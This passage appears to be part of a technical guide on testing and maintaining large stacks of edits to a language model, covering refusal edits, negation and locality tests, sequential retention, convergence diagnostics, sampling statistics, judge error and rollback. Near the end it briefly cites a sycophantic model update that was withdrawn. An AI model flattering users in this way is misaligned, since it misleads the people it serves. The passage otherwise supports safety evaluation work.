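| Stop feeding in the correct answer | 80% | 85% | 79% | 59% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 75% | 78% | 70% | 48% |
| Let the model finish its reply | 53% | 56% | 53% | 11% |

The last change had the largest effect for all four methods. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added something irrelevant or false. A refusal test that checks only the first sentence would miss the same kind of failure, because a model can apologize and then explain how to make the poison.

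Rephrasings should include prompts that reverse the meaning. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used each of nine methods to make 2,000 edits, such as changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English. They then added "not" to the prompt, so that the new answer was wrong. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer to 98% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and to 69% of the negated ones. Unedited models also sometimes mishandle negation, so the edits may not be the only cause. A vendor could test a safety edit similarly by asking the model how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, and then which products to keep apart to avoid making it.

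The harmless prompts need to closely resemble the ones the edit targets. *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested SERAC, which stores edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide when they apply. On MiniGPT-4, a model that reads images and text, SERAC preserved more than 99% of answers to unrelated text questions but fewer than 5% of answers about images similar to the edited ones. For refusal edits, a useful pattern is the set of harmless prompts that Canesse and colleagues wrote to share a dangerous request's structure or key words.

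The vendor should compare the edited model's replies to harmless prompts with the unedited model's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in one batch. The share of neighbouring facts for which the model preferred the original answer to the new one fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%. But the model's most likely next token changed for 23% of the prompts. Some of these changes are harmless, such as "MIT" in place of the institute's full name, so the vendor should read the changed replies before counting them as failures.

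### Rechecking after every batch

Many evaluations reload the original model before each edit, as *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains, so the edits cannot interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues instead made 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as they added more edits, and new batches also became less effective. In a test with 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate across all methods and models was about 9%.

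The same kind of recheck can also show that the earlier edits in a stack still work. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports only a modest decline in performance on earlier batches over five rounds of training on stories about the new facts.

A low average can mean that old edits have stopped working or that some edits never worked. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these cases by comparing the earliest and latest quarters of a sequence of edits. With fine-tuning, the latest edits scored much higher, so the model had forgotten earlier ones. With WISE, both quarters scored low, which suggests that some edits never worked. The vendor should therefore score each edit on the day it is applied and calculate retention only for edits that worked then.

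The test should also report edit success separately from performance on unrelated prompts. In the same study, GRACE and a version of WISE kept unrelated answers the same over long sequences of edits, so they looked stable even as fewer and fewer of the edits worked.

General benchmarks can't replace these checks. Kolbeinsson and colleagues' two models had equal MMLU scores but differed by 0.24 in edit success. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* describes damage that tests of the edits would also miss. After 1,000 LoRA edits with cautious settings, a Qwen model's MMLU score was unchanged. But when the model was given correct, outdated and misleading documents, its accuracy on facts that none of the edits had changed was 47%, down from 59% before editing. A vendor whose model reads documents or web pages should include such a test.

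The tests should run on the version that users receive, because an edit that passes on the full model may fail on a compressed one. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that factual edits deteriorate as compression increases. With quantisation, the steepest losses came between four and two bits.

### Repeating the edits on a spare copy

The vendor needs to apply the whole list of edits several times to a spare copy of the model, because a single pass doesn't show whether the corrections are shrinking. For each edit, it should record the error just before the correction and the distance the weights move. In the two-key example, the corrections for edit 1 are 1, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26 over the first four passes. Each is 0.64 times the one before, so the vendor can predict that the error will fall below 1% of its starting value after 11 passes.

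Measuring only at the end of each pass isn't enough to detect a conflict, because with convex constraints the change between passes shrinks to zero even when the constraints are incompatible. The targets also have to stay fixed, or the corrections will partly reflect changes in the targets. With fine-tuning, the vendor should stop each run when the edit meets its target, since a fixed number of steps can overshoot the target.

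The vendor should then apply a sample of edits to the released model in reverse order. Reversing 50 edits swaps the order of all 1,225 pairs among them. Only about one in 400 random samples of 50 from a stack of 1,000 would include any particular pair, so choosing edits on related subjects is better.

Testing the edits in only one other order may not show how much the results can vary. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* reports three runs of the same 1,000 edits on Mistral 7B, each in a different order. A measure of the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose by 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15 in the three runs. Sensitivity to order shows that edits interfere, but compatible edits can interfere too, as the toxicity and bias edits do.

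For the joint fit, the vendor trains a fresh copy of the released model on all the constraints at once and runs the same tests on it. The vendor can then apply each edit once to another copy of the joint model. If the joint model already satisfies an edit's constraint, the edit should barely change it. The vendor can't run this check for unlearning requests if it has deleted the data.

Fitting all the edits together can work better than stacking them and still work poorly. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best with all the edits in one batch and much worse with smaller batches. But no method got more than 30% of 1,000 edits to work at any batch size they tried.

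### Reading the signs

The table assumes several passes with fixed targets. None of these signs is proof, because the projection results behind them assume simpler constraints than a language model has.

| What the vendor observes | Likely reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and errors shrink by a steady factor | The edits are compatible | Another order or starting point may give a different result |
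| Corrections and errors shrink slowly | The constraints are nearly parallel | Edits that close only part of each gap also settle slowly |
| Corrections stay large, but end-of-pass models stop changing | The edits are incompatible, or the model is in a non-convex trap | Nearly parallel constraints can look the same for hundreds of passes |
| Corrections stay large, but a joint fit succeeds | The model is in a non-convex trap | The joint model may satisfy only the training examples |
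| Corrections stay large, and joint fits keep failing on the same edits | Those edits are incompatible | The training settings may be wrong or the adapter too small |
| Corrections shrink, but errors don't | The model is drifting in a trap | The tests may cover prompts that the constraint leaves out |
| Corrections for the same edit keep growing | The edits are damaging the model | The targets may have moved |

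A steady convergence rate doesn't show that the constraints are convex. *Local convergence for alternating and averaged nonconvex projections* (Lewis, Luke and Malick, 2007) proves that projections between nonconvex sets can converge at a steady rate if they start close enough to a point where the sets intersect transversally. The rate therefore describes only the region around the current model.

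The first few passes can also suggest the wrong limit. Suppose the corrections for one edit are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. They are approaching 1, which would mean a permanent conflict, but the first two also fit a sequence that shrinks toward zero by a quarter each time. The ratio between successive corrections rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and then 0.9, which is a warning that the corrections may not reach zero. A compatible stack can also produce rising ratios if some of its constraints meet at large angles and settle quickly while others meet at small angles.

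Compatible edits are hardest to distinguish from incompatible ones when their keys are almost identical but their targets differ. If the two painkiller keys were only 1 degree apart, the correction for edit 1 would still be 0.97 after 100 passes, compared with 1 at the start. The model would move only about 0.017 units from the end of one pass to the end of the next. A vendor would probably conclude that the edits contradict each other, although a joint solution exists about 57 units from the starting point. For linear constraints like these, solving for both edits at once shows whether they are compatible.

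A non-convex trap can produce the same record. Suppose edit A requires the second parameter to be zero, while edit B requires the parameters to be either (0, 1) or (5, 0). If the model starts at the origin, edit B moves it to (0, 1), the nearer point, and edit A moves it back. Every correction is one unit long and every pass ends at the origin, as with two parallel lines. However, (5, 0) satisfies both edits, and a joint fit that found it would reveal the trap.

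Such traps also occur in phase retrieval, the practical problem of reconstructing a signal from measurements that record its strength but not its phase. *Phase retrieval with random Gaussian sensing vectors by alternating projections* (Waldspurger, 2016) describes stagnation points, where one projection exactly undoes the other although a solution exists. With enough random measurements, a carefully chosen starting point leads to the solution with high probability. A vendor could similarly restart the passes from a slightly altered copy of the joint model. If the corrections then shrink to zero, the original run was probably in a trap or settling very slowly.

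The joint fit can also miss conflicts, because a large model can memorise conflicting replies to the training prompts. The vendor should test the fitted model on rephrasings kept out of training. The same test helps when corrections shrink but errors don't. If the model succeeds on the training prompts but fails on the rephrasings, the constraint is too narrow and more passes won't help.

### The numbers for 1,000 edits

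If a vendor has made 1,000 edits and 99% of them still hold, ten are broken. The 99% figure doesn't show whether those ten were meant to adjust the model's tone or to stop it from giving instructions for making a poison.

If each of 1,000 edits holds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For a 95% chance that all of them hold, each edit would need a probability of about 0.99995. Real failures probably cluster, because similar edits disturb one another. Clustering makes it more likely than under independence that no edit has failed, but once one fails, similar edits are more likely to have failed too, so the vendor should check those closely.

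Rechecking only a sample of the edits can easily miss broken ones. If ten of the 1,000 edits are broken and the vendor tests 100 at random, it has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. It would have to test about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Testing every combination of edits takes too long. A stack of 1,000 edits contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If each joint fit took one minute, which is optimistic for a language model, the pairs would take 347 days and the triples 316 years. Even then, the vendor could miss a conflict that appears only among four or more edits.

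The number of prompts used to test each edit also limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. If a model passes all 300 of 300 independent prompts, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass them all only 4.9% of the time. With 20 prompts and no failures, the upper bound is about 14%.

That confidence applies to one edit at a time. If each of the 1,000 edits failed on 1% of prompts, about 49 would pass all 300 test prompts. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 edits have failure rates below 1%, the vendor needs to test each one on about 990 prompts.

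These bounds also hold only if the prompts are independent and typical of real use. Three hundred paraphrases from one language model may provide much less information than 300 requests from different people. Attackers search for prompts that make the model fail, so their success rate can be far higher than 1%. Even with ordinary users, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 harmful replies per million requests.

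Running 300 prompts for every edit in the stack after each batch of 100 edits would produce 1.65 million replies by the time the stack reached 1,000 edits. Only an automatic judge could score that many, and judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies, an intact edit will show three false failures on average on its 300 prompts, and only about 5% of intact edits will show none. People therefore need to read the reported failures before the vendor acts on them, along with a sample of the passes, since a judge can also miss real failures.

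### Deciding what to do next

The vendor should set a separate failure limit for each edit before it sees the results. It might accept failures on 5% of prompts for an edit about tone, but require no failures on 1,000 prompts for one about poisons. These figures are examples, since no experiment has established safe limits for a stack of safety edits.

The vendor can continue adding edits if every existing edit is within its limit, the model still answers harmless prompts similar to the edited ones, and its general ability is steady. The vendor should also compare the size of each new correction with the size of the same edit on a fresh copy of the released model. A much larger correction on the stacked model is a reason to pause even if all the tests pass, because factual edits have sometimes damaged a model slowly before it suddenly collapsed.

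If edits that once worked are failing and a joint fit satisfies them all, the vendor should retrain the model on all of them together. This also makes sense when the corrections shrink so slowly that the stack would need hundreds of passes. The retraining should start from the released model, because the stacked model contains the damage from earlier edits. The result is a new model, so it has to pass every test again, including those for edits that the stack handled well.

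Rolling back is the right response when a new batch breaks a high-risk edit or causes a sudden loss of general ability. The vendor needs a saved copy of the model from before each batch. A rollback also brings back the problem the new batch fixed, so the vendor may need a temporary measure, such as the system prompt change OpenAI made before withdrawing its sycophantic update. If the batch included unlearning, a rollback undoes that too, and the vendor may have to retrain instead.

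More training can't help if two requirements call for different replies to the same prompt. The vendor should suspect this when joint fits keep failing on the same few edits. Someone should then compare those requirements and look for a prompt on which they conflict. For the two painkiller edits, that prompt is a question about the maximum safe dose that gives no sign of the person's intentions.

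The vendor should send that prompt, along with the replies each requirement allows, to the people who wrote the requirements. They might decide that the model should give the dose printed on the packet, warn about overdoses and say where to find help. Both edits would then have the same target for that question. If the engineers settle the conflict themselves, the outcome may depend on which edit has more training examples.
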